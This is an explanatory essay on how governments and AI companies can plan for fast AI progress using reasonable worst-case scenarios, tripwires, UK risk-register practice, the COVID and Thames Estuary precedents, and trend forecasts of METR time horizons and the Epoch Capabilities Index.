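# Planning for AI progress with worst-case scenarios and tripwires

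## What planning scenarios, forecasts and tripwires are

Planners in governments and AI companies have to prepare for future AI systems without knowing how soon they will exist. One method is to make plans that would still work in a severe but plausible scenario of fast progress, and to agree beforehand which observations would show that progress is even faster than the scenario assumes. The terms "planning scenario", "forecast" and "tripwire" come partly from emergency planning and partly from policy analysis, and they are easy to confuse.

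Suppose a government agency has to prepare for AI systems that can complete, without help, a project that would take a skilled person a month. Preparing takes two years, because the agency must hire specialists, obtain legal powers and build secure facilities. Nobody knows whether such systems will arrive in one year or in six. If the agency starts today and they arrive in one year, it will be ready a year late. If it waits until the date is clear, it will probably be ready even later. But if it starts today and they arrive in six years, it will have paid to stay ready for four years before they arrived.

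A *forecast* states what someone expects to happen, with a probability or a range, such as "there is a 30% chance that AI completes month-long projects within two years". A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, and it needs no probability. The agency might write one in which AI completes week-long projects after six months and month-long projects after twelve, and then work through who would use such systems and what the agency would lack when they arrived. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) describes a scenario as a plausible description of what can happen, not a prediction of what will.

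A *reasonable worst-case scenario* is the most severe version of a risk that planners judge plausible enough to prepare for. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) excludes "highly unlikely extremes" from it, and the Cabinet Office adds that it is not a prediction of the most likely outcome. The agency could use the twelve-month scenario as its reasonable worst case. Arrival in three months would be worse, but the agency leaves it out as too unlikely. The definition doesn't specify how unlikely a scenario must be to be excluded, so the agency has to judge that itself.

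The *planning envelope* is the range of futures the plan must withstand, here arrival in one to six years. Its upper edge is the fastest progress the agency plans for, arrival in one year. The full response takes two years, so the plan must also include a quicker one for that case, perhaps an emergency team on loan from other departments.

An *indicator* is a quantity or event that the agency monitors because it helps show which scenario is unfolding, such as the length of the longest projects that AI systems complete. A *tripwire* consists of a threshold for that indicator, which the agency sets in advance, and the review or action that will follow if the indicator crosses it. For example, if AI completes week-long projects before month six, the director holds a review within two weeks and the emergency team starts work.

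### How a forecast fails and how a scenario fails

One outcome does not refute a 30% forecast either, but forecasts can be scored over many questions. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. A forecaster who said 30% gets 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on AI governance, cites a score of 0.207 for yes-or-no AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which is modestly better than always answering 50%.

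The agency's twelve-month scenario has nothing comparable. If month-long projects turn out to be six years away, the scenario will not have come true, but nobody claimed it would. It was meant to show what the agency would need if progress were fast, and it can fail to do that in two ways.

Events can fall outside a planner's scenarios. AI might complete month-long projects after seven months. Or it might do so on schedule, but in models that anyone can download, when the scenario assumed that a few companies would control access. A planner who thinks only about dates will overlook the second possibility. In *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, a lecture on how analysts handle uncertainty, Walker (2011) points out that planners cannot know what share of possible futures their scenarios cover. They can say only that a policy will do well if the future resembles one of those scenarios.

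The other failure is that the event happens roughly as described but the preparations do not help. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give an example that partly fits both failures. An influenza pandemic was the top risk on the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. A pandemic did come, but the planners had not anticipated that people without symptoms would spread the disease, and Mengesha and colleagues say this made the response ineffective.

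One objection to this approach is that a planner who never has to be right about a date can keep an alarming scenario in force indefinitely and treat every quiet year as luck. The objection seems correct as far as it goes. It is a reason to write down, when the scenario is new, which observations would fall outside it and what each preparation is supposed to achieve, and also to keep forecasting. Convergence Analysis recommends using scenarios alongside forecasts, because most strategies will work in some scenarios and not in others, and the planner then has to ask whether the scenarios where a strategy works are likelier than those where it fails.

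### From predict-then-act to monitor-and-adapt

The traditional way to plan is to predict future conditions and then choose the best action for them. Policy analysts call this *predict-then-act*. Lempert and Miro say in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)* that it works well when uncertainties are small.

Walker gives a good example from his own career. In the early 1970s he and other analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, used fire alarms from 1967 to 1969 to predict what share of alarms from each street box in the Bronx would be for building fires. They predicted under 0.5% for one box and almost 32% for another about three blocks away. In 1970 the first box had no building fires and the second had 25. The analysis led to a new policy of sending fewer units to boxes like the first and more to boxes like the second. It worked because the pattern of alarms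 held steady, and Walker notes it would have worked badly if the pattern had changed from year to year.

Marchau and colleagues give the Channel Tunnel as a counterexample. Most studies of its future traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by ferry operators. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast.

Marchau and colleagues use the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. For AI progress, at least the model and the probabilities are unknown or disputed. Mengesha and colleagues observe that expert estimates of AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude, yet governments still mostly take a predict-then-act approach, ranking risks by likelihood and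 impact. Walker warns that policymakers who see a very wide range of possible outcomes often conclude that they know too little to decide, and do nothing.

The alternative, *monitor-and-adapt*, comes from the field of decision making under deep uncertainty. Marchau and colleagues trace its first step to Assumption-Based Planning, a method that Dewar and others at RAND published in 1993, in which planners look for the assumptions that would make their plan fail if they proved false. Several later methods built on it. In Walker's version, the planner adopts a basic policy now, lists the ways it could fail, chooses "signposts" to watch, and sets a "trigger" value for each, at which a prepared change of policy takes effect. His example is an airport that builds a runway without knowing future demand. If demand grows much faster than expected, delays will drive airlines away, so the airport plans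 in advance how it would move cargo or low-cost flights to neighbouring airports. These plans cost little to prepare and may never be used.

Even with monitoring, the agency has to allow for *lead time*, the time between a warning and the moment when the response must be in place. Suppose its tripwire is AI's first week-long project, and month-long projects follow six months later. A response that takes two years to build will then be eighteen months late, even if the director starts on it immediately. So the agency has to start now on whatever is slow (probably the legal powers) and hold back only what it can finish within the lead time. Estimating that time requires some view of how fast AI will improve, so the agency still needs forecasts, though for a narrower purpose.

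It is hard to show how well the approach works in practice. Walker said in 2011 that researchers had not yet established whether it was valid and effective, and he cited Dewar's point that watching a single plan over time proves nothing unless a rival plan runs in parallel. The case for the approach rests mostly on the argument that the alternatives require knowledge that nobody has.

### Two kinds of tripwire

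In writing about AI, "tripwire" usually means something narrower than Walker's trigger. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses it for a capability that could pose a serious catastrophic risk and would therefore call for strong, possibly costly safeguards. One candidate is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The tripwire is the "if" in an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. The commitment doesn't need a date, so a company can make it without predicting when the capability will appear.

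Crossing a tripwire on pace instead shows that AI is improving faster than the planning scenario allowed. The agency's rule about week-long projects before month six is an example. Completing a week-long project may be harmless in itself, but completing one that early undermines the assumption on which the agency based its timetable.

Either tripwire can go off without the other. If a model that can guide a novice to a weapon appears in the same month as in the scenario, the developer must apply its safeguards, but the agency can keep its timetable. AI may also be half a year ahead of the scenario on ordinary software projects without showing any dangerous capability. The agency then has to revise its plan, though no model needs new restrictions. A government that has only the dangerous-capability tripwire will not learn that its schedule was wrong until the day it needs the response.

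The two overlap in one capability on Karnofsky's list, the ability to automate AI research and development or speed it up dramatically. That capability requires safeguards, and it also gives planners a reason to expect faster progress from then on.

### How the time horizon and the Epoch index work

An indicator such as "the length of project that AI can complete" needs a way to measure it. The best-known measure is the *50% time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

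METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks, it uses estimates instead. An AI system then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that shows the success rate falling from near 100% to near zero as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

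METR also reports an 80% horizon, and it is much shorter. Write h for the 50% horizon and t for the length of a task. The fitted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

where β is the steepness of the curve. At t = h this gives one half. For 80% the exponent term β · log₂(h/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β in its original study at roughly 0.6, so log₂(h/t) comes to about 2.3. The task has to be 2.3 halvings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a fifth as long. A system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about two, though the steepness varies between systems.

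If a system completes month-long projects half the time, its horizon must double 2.3 times before it completes them four times in five. If the horizon doubled every four months, that would take about nine months. If the agency writes its tripwire as "AI completes month-long projects" without giving a success rate, people could disagree throughout those nine months about whether it has been crossed.

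People often misread the measure. According to a January note by one of its main authors (METR, 2026), the hours describe how hard a task is for a person, not how long an AI can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. The 50% is a success rate across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people as new to the problem as a newly hired contractor would be, and real work is often messier than the tasks in the set.

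There are also doubts about the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. In a March analysis of modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that the limited choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. It also notes that no task in the set was longer than 30 hours, while a working month is about 160 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*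 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Before that update, the agency would have had to extrapolate to tell whether AI had reached its month-long threshold.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. It covers more than one set of timed tasks does, and the agency could use it to see whether progress is speeding up. But its points do not translate directly into hours of work, so the agency would need another measure to tell when models can complete month-long projects.

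## How governments choose and use reasonable worst cases

Emergency planners had to decide how severe a flood or pandemic to prepare for long before anyone asked the same question about AI. The UK is a useful example because its government publishes much of its method, and because COVID-19 severely tested one of its worst cases. The government assesses the most serious risks to the country in its internal, classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a public version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios.

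### From a risk to a planning assumption

Every risk in the assessment has an owner, usually a government department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials draw up the list of risks by consulting experts in government, the devolved administrations, universities and industry. Each owner then assesses the likelihood and impact of its own risks, and panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge the results.

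The owner has to pick one version of the risk to assess. A river flood, for example, could last a day or a month. The UK government's version lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The definition of a reasonable worst case sets no threshold, so in practice the owner and the expert panels decide which floods are too extreme to count.

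Their choice affects the score. Likelihood is scored from 1 to 5: below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2–1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4, and above 25% scores 5. Suppose a department thinks there is a 4% chance of a one-week flood and a 0.5% chance of a three-week flood. Writing up the shorter flood gives a likelihood score of 3, while writing up the longer one lowers it to 2 and may raise the impact score. Two departments could therefore score the same river differently, and their scores can't be properly compared if they choose scenarios of different severity.

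The percentage is the chance that the worst case happens at least once during the assessment period, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*. The period is five years for non-malicious risks and two years for malicious ones, which makes comparison harder still. If P is the chance over n years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A pandemic scores 4, meaning a 5–25% chance over five years, or between 1% and 5.6% a year. A sophisticated cyber attack on data centres, one of the new entries for 2026, also scores 4, but its 5–25% chance is over two years. That makes its yearly chance between 2.5% and 13.4%, more than twice as high.

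Impact also runs from 1 to 5. Owners consider seven kinds of harm, including those to human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment, and the most severe consequences drive the overall score. The data centre attack rates as "moderate", which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Because the scale stops at 5, or "catastrophic", a scenario ten times worse than one that scores 5 also gets a 5. Hilton told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which draws on twelve interviews with civil servants, that the capped scale plays down high-impact risks and that using reasonable worst cases made the assessment unclear and hard to use.

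The scenario then gives planners figures to work with. The current pandemic scenario assumes that half the population falls ill and that health and social care services face much higher demand for several years. A food distributor can use it to work out how many drivers might be off sick at once, and a hospital can estimate how long it would need extra staff. The government plans for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, rather than preparing a separate response for every risk. It keeps stockpiles and expert teams that it can use whatever the cause. In 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to extend this kind of capability-based planning to AI.

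### The two-year horizon, the likelihood floor and AI

Mengesha and colleagues also report that the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. If so, the assessment would exclude many AI scenarios before anyone examined them.

Official documents only partly support the claim about the horizon. The government uses two years for malicious risks because such threats can change quickly. It also used two years for other risks until the 2023 register, when it moved them to five years after a review of the method that included challenge from the Royal Academy of Engineering. In January 2023, a peer complained that the government seemed unwilling to look beyond five years, and the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, agreed that the next five years were the main focus (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks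 (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

The government's public guide doesn't mention a likelihood floor, and its lowest band is "<0.2%". A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is about 0.005% over five years, one-fortieth of that band's upper limit. The classified assessment could therefore apply a floor that low without it showing in the public scores, but the published method doesn't confirm that it does.

For AI, the division between acute and chronic risks probably matters more than either number. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as a chronic risk. However, Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) quotes the register as describing AI's implications as "spanning chronic and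 acute". The same edition limited the register's scored scenarios to acute risks. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) now covers 26 chronic risks separately, using a different method.

The 2026 guide still classes AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. AI therefore has no reasonable worst case of its own among the acute risks. But the owner of each acute risk must show how chronic risks could make that risk worse. For example, the owner of the cyber attack risk must consider that AI can make attacks faster and easier to launch.

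In February 2026 an MP, Iqbal Mohamed, asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI (Cabinet Office, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister, Dan Jarvis, didn't say whether it would, but pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that does include such scenarios.

The chronic label fits some effects of AI, such as gradual changes in employment, but fits others badly. In October 2026 the government announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), warns that a major incident of this kind could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. That description is close to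 the government's definition of an acute risk. On the pace of AI progress, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explores several possible futures, but these are not part of the register and don't set a worst case for departments to plan against.

### Pandemic influenza and COVID-19

Before 2020 the register had one entry for pandemic influenza and another for emerging infectious diseases. In the 2017 edition's influenza scenario, half the population develops symptoms and between 20,000 and 750,000 people die. If half of 60 million people fall ill and 2.5% of those die, the toll is 750,000, and those were the planning rates in the government's 2011 influenza strategy. For emerging infectious diseases, the worst case in the register was several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths.

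Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the Lords committee on risk planning, reminded the House of this in January 2023. By then, according to Hansard (2023), COVID-19 had killed about 211,000 people in the UK, roughly two thousand times the figure for a new disease. He also recalled a senior official telling the committee that other governments considered the UK's risk assessment a gold standard.

But 211,000 is well within the range for influenza, so the planners had considered a pandemic that killed this many people. They expected influenza to cause it and had built the response around that virus. The government held large stocks of influenza antivirals and had arranged in advance to buy an influenza vaccine, neither of which was of any use against a coronavirus.

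The 2011 strategy also assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with absences and deaths. When the UK came to rely on large-scale testing and contact tracing, and on telling most people to stay at home, it had no worked-out plan for either. Protective equipment bought for influenza was still useful at first, and the Coronavirus Act 2020 started from an emergency bill that officials had already drafted for an influenza pandemic.

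The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the reliance on a single reasonable worst case for each risk and called for governments to assess a wider range of scenarios. It also called for risk assessments to consider how to prevent or limit an emergency, as well as how to deal with its consequences. A planner who takes 750,000 deaths as given will tend to focus on how many mortuary places the country needs and may never consider how to reduce the number of deaths.

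The Royal Academy of Engineering had made a similar point when it reviewed the government's method, recommending that planners develop several scenarios for a risk to explore the uncertainty. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found that the government's assessment was biased against unlikely but severe risks and was not rigorous enough to justify people's confidence in it. It went further than the Academy, recommending a move away from forecasting separate risks and towards general resilience, meaning the ability to cope with emergencies nobody has anticipated. The government replied in 2022 that it agreed with the spirit of the report, but the register still assesses risks one at a time.

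Influenza caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so planners were sensible to put it at the top of the list. The figure of 100 deaths is harder to defend, because it was based on what had happened so far rather than on what was plausible. Planners probably inferred it from SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases that caused very few cases in the UK. Two outbreaks are not much evidence about what the next coronavirus could do, and neither gave planners a reason to think that such a disease couldn't spread widely.

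The government has since changed the scenarios. The main pandemic risk in the 2026 register is now "disease X", an unknown pathogen, though the assumption that half the population falls ill is unchanged from the influenza scenario. The UK Health Security Agency's more detailed *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) has a separate worst case for each of many threats, including diseases spread through air, contact, insects and food. Because a pandemic affects every department, the Cabinet Office now has an explicit leading role in planning for it, according to a UK Government update (2025).

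### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Flood planners in London have used an extreme scenario differently. The Thames Barrier has protected the city from tidal floods since the early 1980s, but its designers allowed for rising seas only until about 2030. In 2012 the Environment Agency published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan to protect the estuary for the rest of the century. More than a million people live on the land at risk.

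The plan assumes that water levels will rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100. It also includes an extreme scenario to establish how much it might have to cope with. This scenario was originally a rise of 4.2 metres in the highest water levels, but it was reduced to 2.7 metres after further research on melting ice and storm surges.

The Environment Agency used the 2.7-metre figure to check that it would still have a workable option if the sea rose that much, rather than building defences for it. For a moderate rise, it can improve the existing barrier and raise the walls and embankments along the river. If that stops being enough, it can build a new barrier further downstream. The most extreme rise might require a barrage, a permanent structure across the river with locks for ships. Policy analysts call such a sequence an *adaptation pathway*. Each option works up to a certain water level,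 and planners have to switch to the next one before the water reaches that level.

Because a new barrier takes decades to plan and build, the agency has to work backwards from the sea level at which the old one fails. Suppose the existing defences can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise, and the replacement takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 6 millimetres a year, the defences will last 100 years and the agency can wait 70 years before deciding. If it rises two and a half times as fast, at 15 millimetres a year, the defences will last 40 years and the agency has to decide within 10, a seventh of the time.

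The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the height of storm surges, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. It does an interim review every five years and a full review every ten. After the first full review, it updated the plan in 2023 and brought some of the work forward. It now wants to raise the defences upstream of the barrier by 2050, fifteen years earlier than it first intended. It plans to decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the barrier, and to finish that work by 2070.

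Monitoring and scheduled reviews have already changed what the agency does and when. The plan has not yet been tested in the extreme case, because the sea has not risen anywhere near 2.7 metres and no decision to switch to a new barrier has come due. A plan that delays large spending until the evidence is clearer also depends on a future government paying when the time comes.

### What makes an upper bound useful

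The influenza plan and the Thames plan both had a severe worst case, and the influenza scenario was arguably more severe relative to what then happened. Severity therefore can't explain why the influenza plan served its users poorly while the Thames plan has worked so far.

Part of the explanation is that the influenza planners varied the number of deaths but not the kind of disease. Adding a scenario with a million influenza deaths would have led them to buy more antivirals. A scenario with 100,000 deaths from a disease that spreads without symptoms would have revealed that they had no way to test people in large numbers. A second scenario is worth writing if it would reveal a different gap in the preparations, and having many scenarios doesn't ensure that they will. Mengesha and colleagues note that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency planned against fifteen national scenarios, of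 which twelve involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed towards terrorism. An agency planning for AI could make the same mistake by writing five scenarios that differ only in the year when a powerful system arrives.

The Thames planners could also explain why they had chosen 2.7 metres and what evidence would change it. They lowered the figure when research on ice and storm surges gave them a reason to. The public register gave no comparable argument for the figure of 100 deaths from a new disease, so an outside virologist would have had trouble challenging it. (The Lords committee thought the government kept far too much of its risk planning secret.) A worst case should come with a stated criterion for what counts as plausible, even if it is only that a named panel put the chance of anything worse below 1%.

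Choosing a reasonable worst case will be harder for AI. Physics limits how quickly ice can melt and how high a storm can push the sea, and no disease can infect more than 100% of a population. The supply of chips and electricity limits how fast companies can train AI systems, but researchers disagree about how tightly it limits what those systems can do. There is also less history to go on. Tide gauges in the Thames go back to the nineteenth century, while METR's measurements of AI time horizons begin with a model from 2019. Planners who set the upper bound for AI at the fastest progress seen so far are reasoning much like the planners who put the worst case for a new disease at 100 deaths.

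How often a worst case needs reviewing depends on how fast the risk changes. Reviewing it every ten years is sensible for the sea, but AI needs more frequent reviews. Professional Security's *What experts say about risks* reports that the government now updates its assessments of national risks several times a year, and this would suit AI better. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and more than thirty-thousandfold in five. A worst case that was severe when an agency wrote it could be out of date before the first annual review. The government assesses malicious risks over only two years because they can change quickly, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

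A review also has to be able to change what the government does. The Thames planners know which option they would turn to if the water rose faster than expected, and roughly how long it would take to build. In early 2020 British officials could see that the new virus was not the influenza in their scenario, but they had no second pandemic plan to switch to, and by then they could do little except improvise.

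The Thames approach of waiting and then switching works because the sea rises slowly compared with the time it takes to build a barrier. A pandemic moves much faster than anyone can build a testing system, so that kind of preparation has to be done beforehand. AI is probably closer to the pandemic, at least for responses that need new laws or buildings. Unlike rising seas or a pandemic, AI is controlled by people. The sea will rise at the same speed whatever the Environment Agency decides about its barrier, but governments and AI companies can influence how fast AI improves, so an agency's upper bound depends partly on what it expects them to do.

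## What trend-based forecasts of AI progress can and cannot supply

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to assume that it will continue at its past rate. Forecasters call the resulting path a *trend baseline*. They most often extend the trends in METR's 50% time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen steadily enough for a trend to be useful, but the forecast depends heavily on which years of data the forecaster uses.

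### The exponential model

If the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, it follows

H(t) = H0 · 2^((t − t0)/D)

where H0 is the horizon on a starting date t0 and D is the doubling time. After one doubling time the horizon is 2 × H0, and after three it is 8 × H0.

To estimate D, analysts take the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, which turns the curve into a straight line:

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H0 + (t − t0)/D

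They plot the models that set a record at release against their release dates and fit a line by least squares. The slope is the number of doublings per day, so D, the doubling time in days, is one divided by the slope.

The doubling time, D, can be calculated from just two models. In METR's January 2026 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 273 days later, has one of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, so D is about 113 days. But METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and D would be 182 days at the low end and 76 at the high end. An estimate from a line fitted to a dozen models depends much less on any one of them.

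METR also tried other curves and found that an exponential fitted the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. METR does not use an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because growth has not slowed yet and small differences in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. An exponential forecast therefore leaves out a ceiling that may exist but that nobody can estimate.

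### Doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon with a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and said that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated. METR (2026) gives these doubling times, with confidence intervals in brackets where it calculated them:

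| Models released since | Original tasks | Enlarged set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the 196 days for the enlarged set includes the old estimates for them.

The choice of starting year makes more difference than the statistical error for any one period. With the enlarged set, the interval for models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes both 89 and 196. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the models' attempts at them, so it shows how much the answer might change with different tasks, but not whether 2023 was the right year to start.

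The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. Enlarging the task set shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Fitting a trend to a long period works well if the underlying process has not changed, since it averages over more models. A short period shows a change sooner, but it contains few models, and an analyst who picks the starting year after seeing a burst of progress will tend to overestimate the rate of progress. Which period is better depends on whether something about AI development really changed in 2023 or 2024, so statistics can't determine the choice.

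Most later estimates are around four months. Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and his colleague Eli Lifland now uses 4.5. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also given figures of about four months. Newsroom America attributes the four-month figure to METR's original chart, although the original paper's estimate was seven.

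According to Poleg's *Old/New*, a collection of charts on technology and the economy, METR's results up to April 2026 give a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Four months, or 122 days, is close to the second figure and well above the 89 days that METR found for models since 2024.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same.

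The slope would be wrong if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and uses estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, the newest models look better than they are and D comes out too short. METR acknowledged in its January note that this could lead it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

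### From twelve hours to the end of 2026

METR puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it would double 2.5 times in the 329 days from the release to the end of the year, reaching about 69 hours. The table also shows when the horizon would reach 160 hours, or one working month.

| Doubling time | Doublings by end of 2026 | Horizon at end of 2026 | Horizon reaches 160 hours |
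|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.7 | 38 hours | February 2028 |
| 131 days | 2.5 | 69 hours | June 2027 |
| 89 days | 3.7 | 157 hours | January 2027 |

If the agency that needs two years to prepare for month-long projects had started work when Opus 4.6 came out, it would be ready just in time with the slowest doubling time and thirteen months late with the fastest.

The three forecasts for the end of 2026 differ by a factor of four. The forecast using only models since 2023 ranges from 50 to 101 hours across its confidence interval, a factor of two. The gap between the forecasts grows quickly. By the end of 2027, the slowest doubling time gives about 140 hours and the fastest about 2,700, more than a year of full-time work.

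The table mixes two versions of METR's method. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The twelve-hour figure dates from after the correction, and the three doubling times from before it. The correction probably has little effect on the doubling times. Cutting the newest horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen an 89-day doubling time measured over two years by roughly four days. There is no sign of a large change in the later figures of 188 and 129 days either.

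The starting value is a bigger problem. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from twelve hours to just over seven. The difference came almost entirely from a few tasks on which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. If the starting value is twice as high as it should be, every date in the table moves later by one doubling time, which is three months in the fastest case and six and a half in the slowest.

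The forecast date also depends on whether the extrapolation starts from the latest model or from the fitted line. METR's January note extends the long-run trend, with a doubling time of six to seven months, to a one-month horizon in 2030. The slowest row of the table uses almost the same doubling time but gives February 2028, because it starts from Opus 4.6, which was well above the long-run line. Starting from the latest record makes sense if progress has sped up, but if that model was a lucky outlier, all the dates in the table will be too early.

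METR could not check these forecasts during the year because its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours until it added longer tasks in November.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A *confidence interval* for the trend is a range for the line itself, while a *prediction interval* is a range for a single new model. The prediction interval is wider because models scatter around the line. For example, a model may be unusually good at the kind of task METR uses. Measurement error adds to the scatter.

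The size of the difference is easiest to see in doublings. Suppose the trend gives 64 hours for a certain date, the standard error of the line at that date is 0.2 doublings, and individual models typically fall 0.5 doublings above or below it. A 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors either side, or 0.4 doublings, which gives 49 to 84 hours. For the prediction interval, the two sources of error combine as

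√(0.2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.54

Twice that is 1.08 doublings, so the interval is 30 to 135 hours. More data would narrow the first interval almost to nothing, but the scatter of the models would keep the second at least as wide as about 32 to 128 hours.

A planner who confuses the two will raise false alarms. In this example, a 110-hour horizon is far outside the confidence interval but ordinary for a single model. Several such models in a row would be needed to suggest that the trend had changed.

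Both intervals assume that the line stays straight. If developers find a better way to train models, progress can speed up, and the old line's errors can't be used to estimate by how much. The 95% figure holds only if nothing important changes, and planners worry mainly that something will.

### The acceleration in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives an example of such a change. Epoch AI analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest score to date when released. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 afterwards.

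Epoch is fairly confident that the rate changed but much less sure when. In 80–90% of its resampled datasets, two lines described the data better than one, with the exact share depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line. The 90% interval for the date of the break is March 2023 to August 2024, and the 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so progress may have accelerated gradually.

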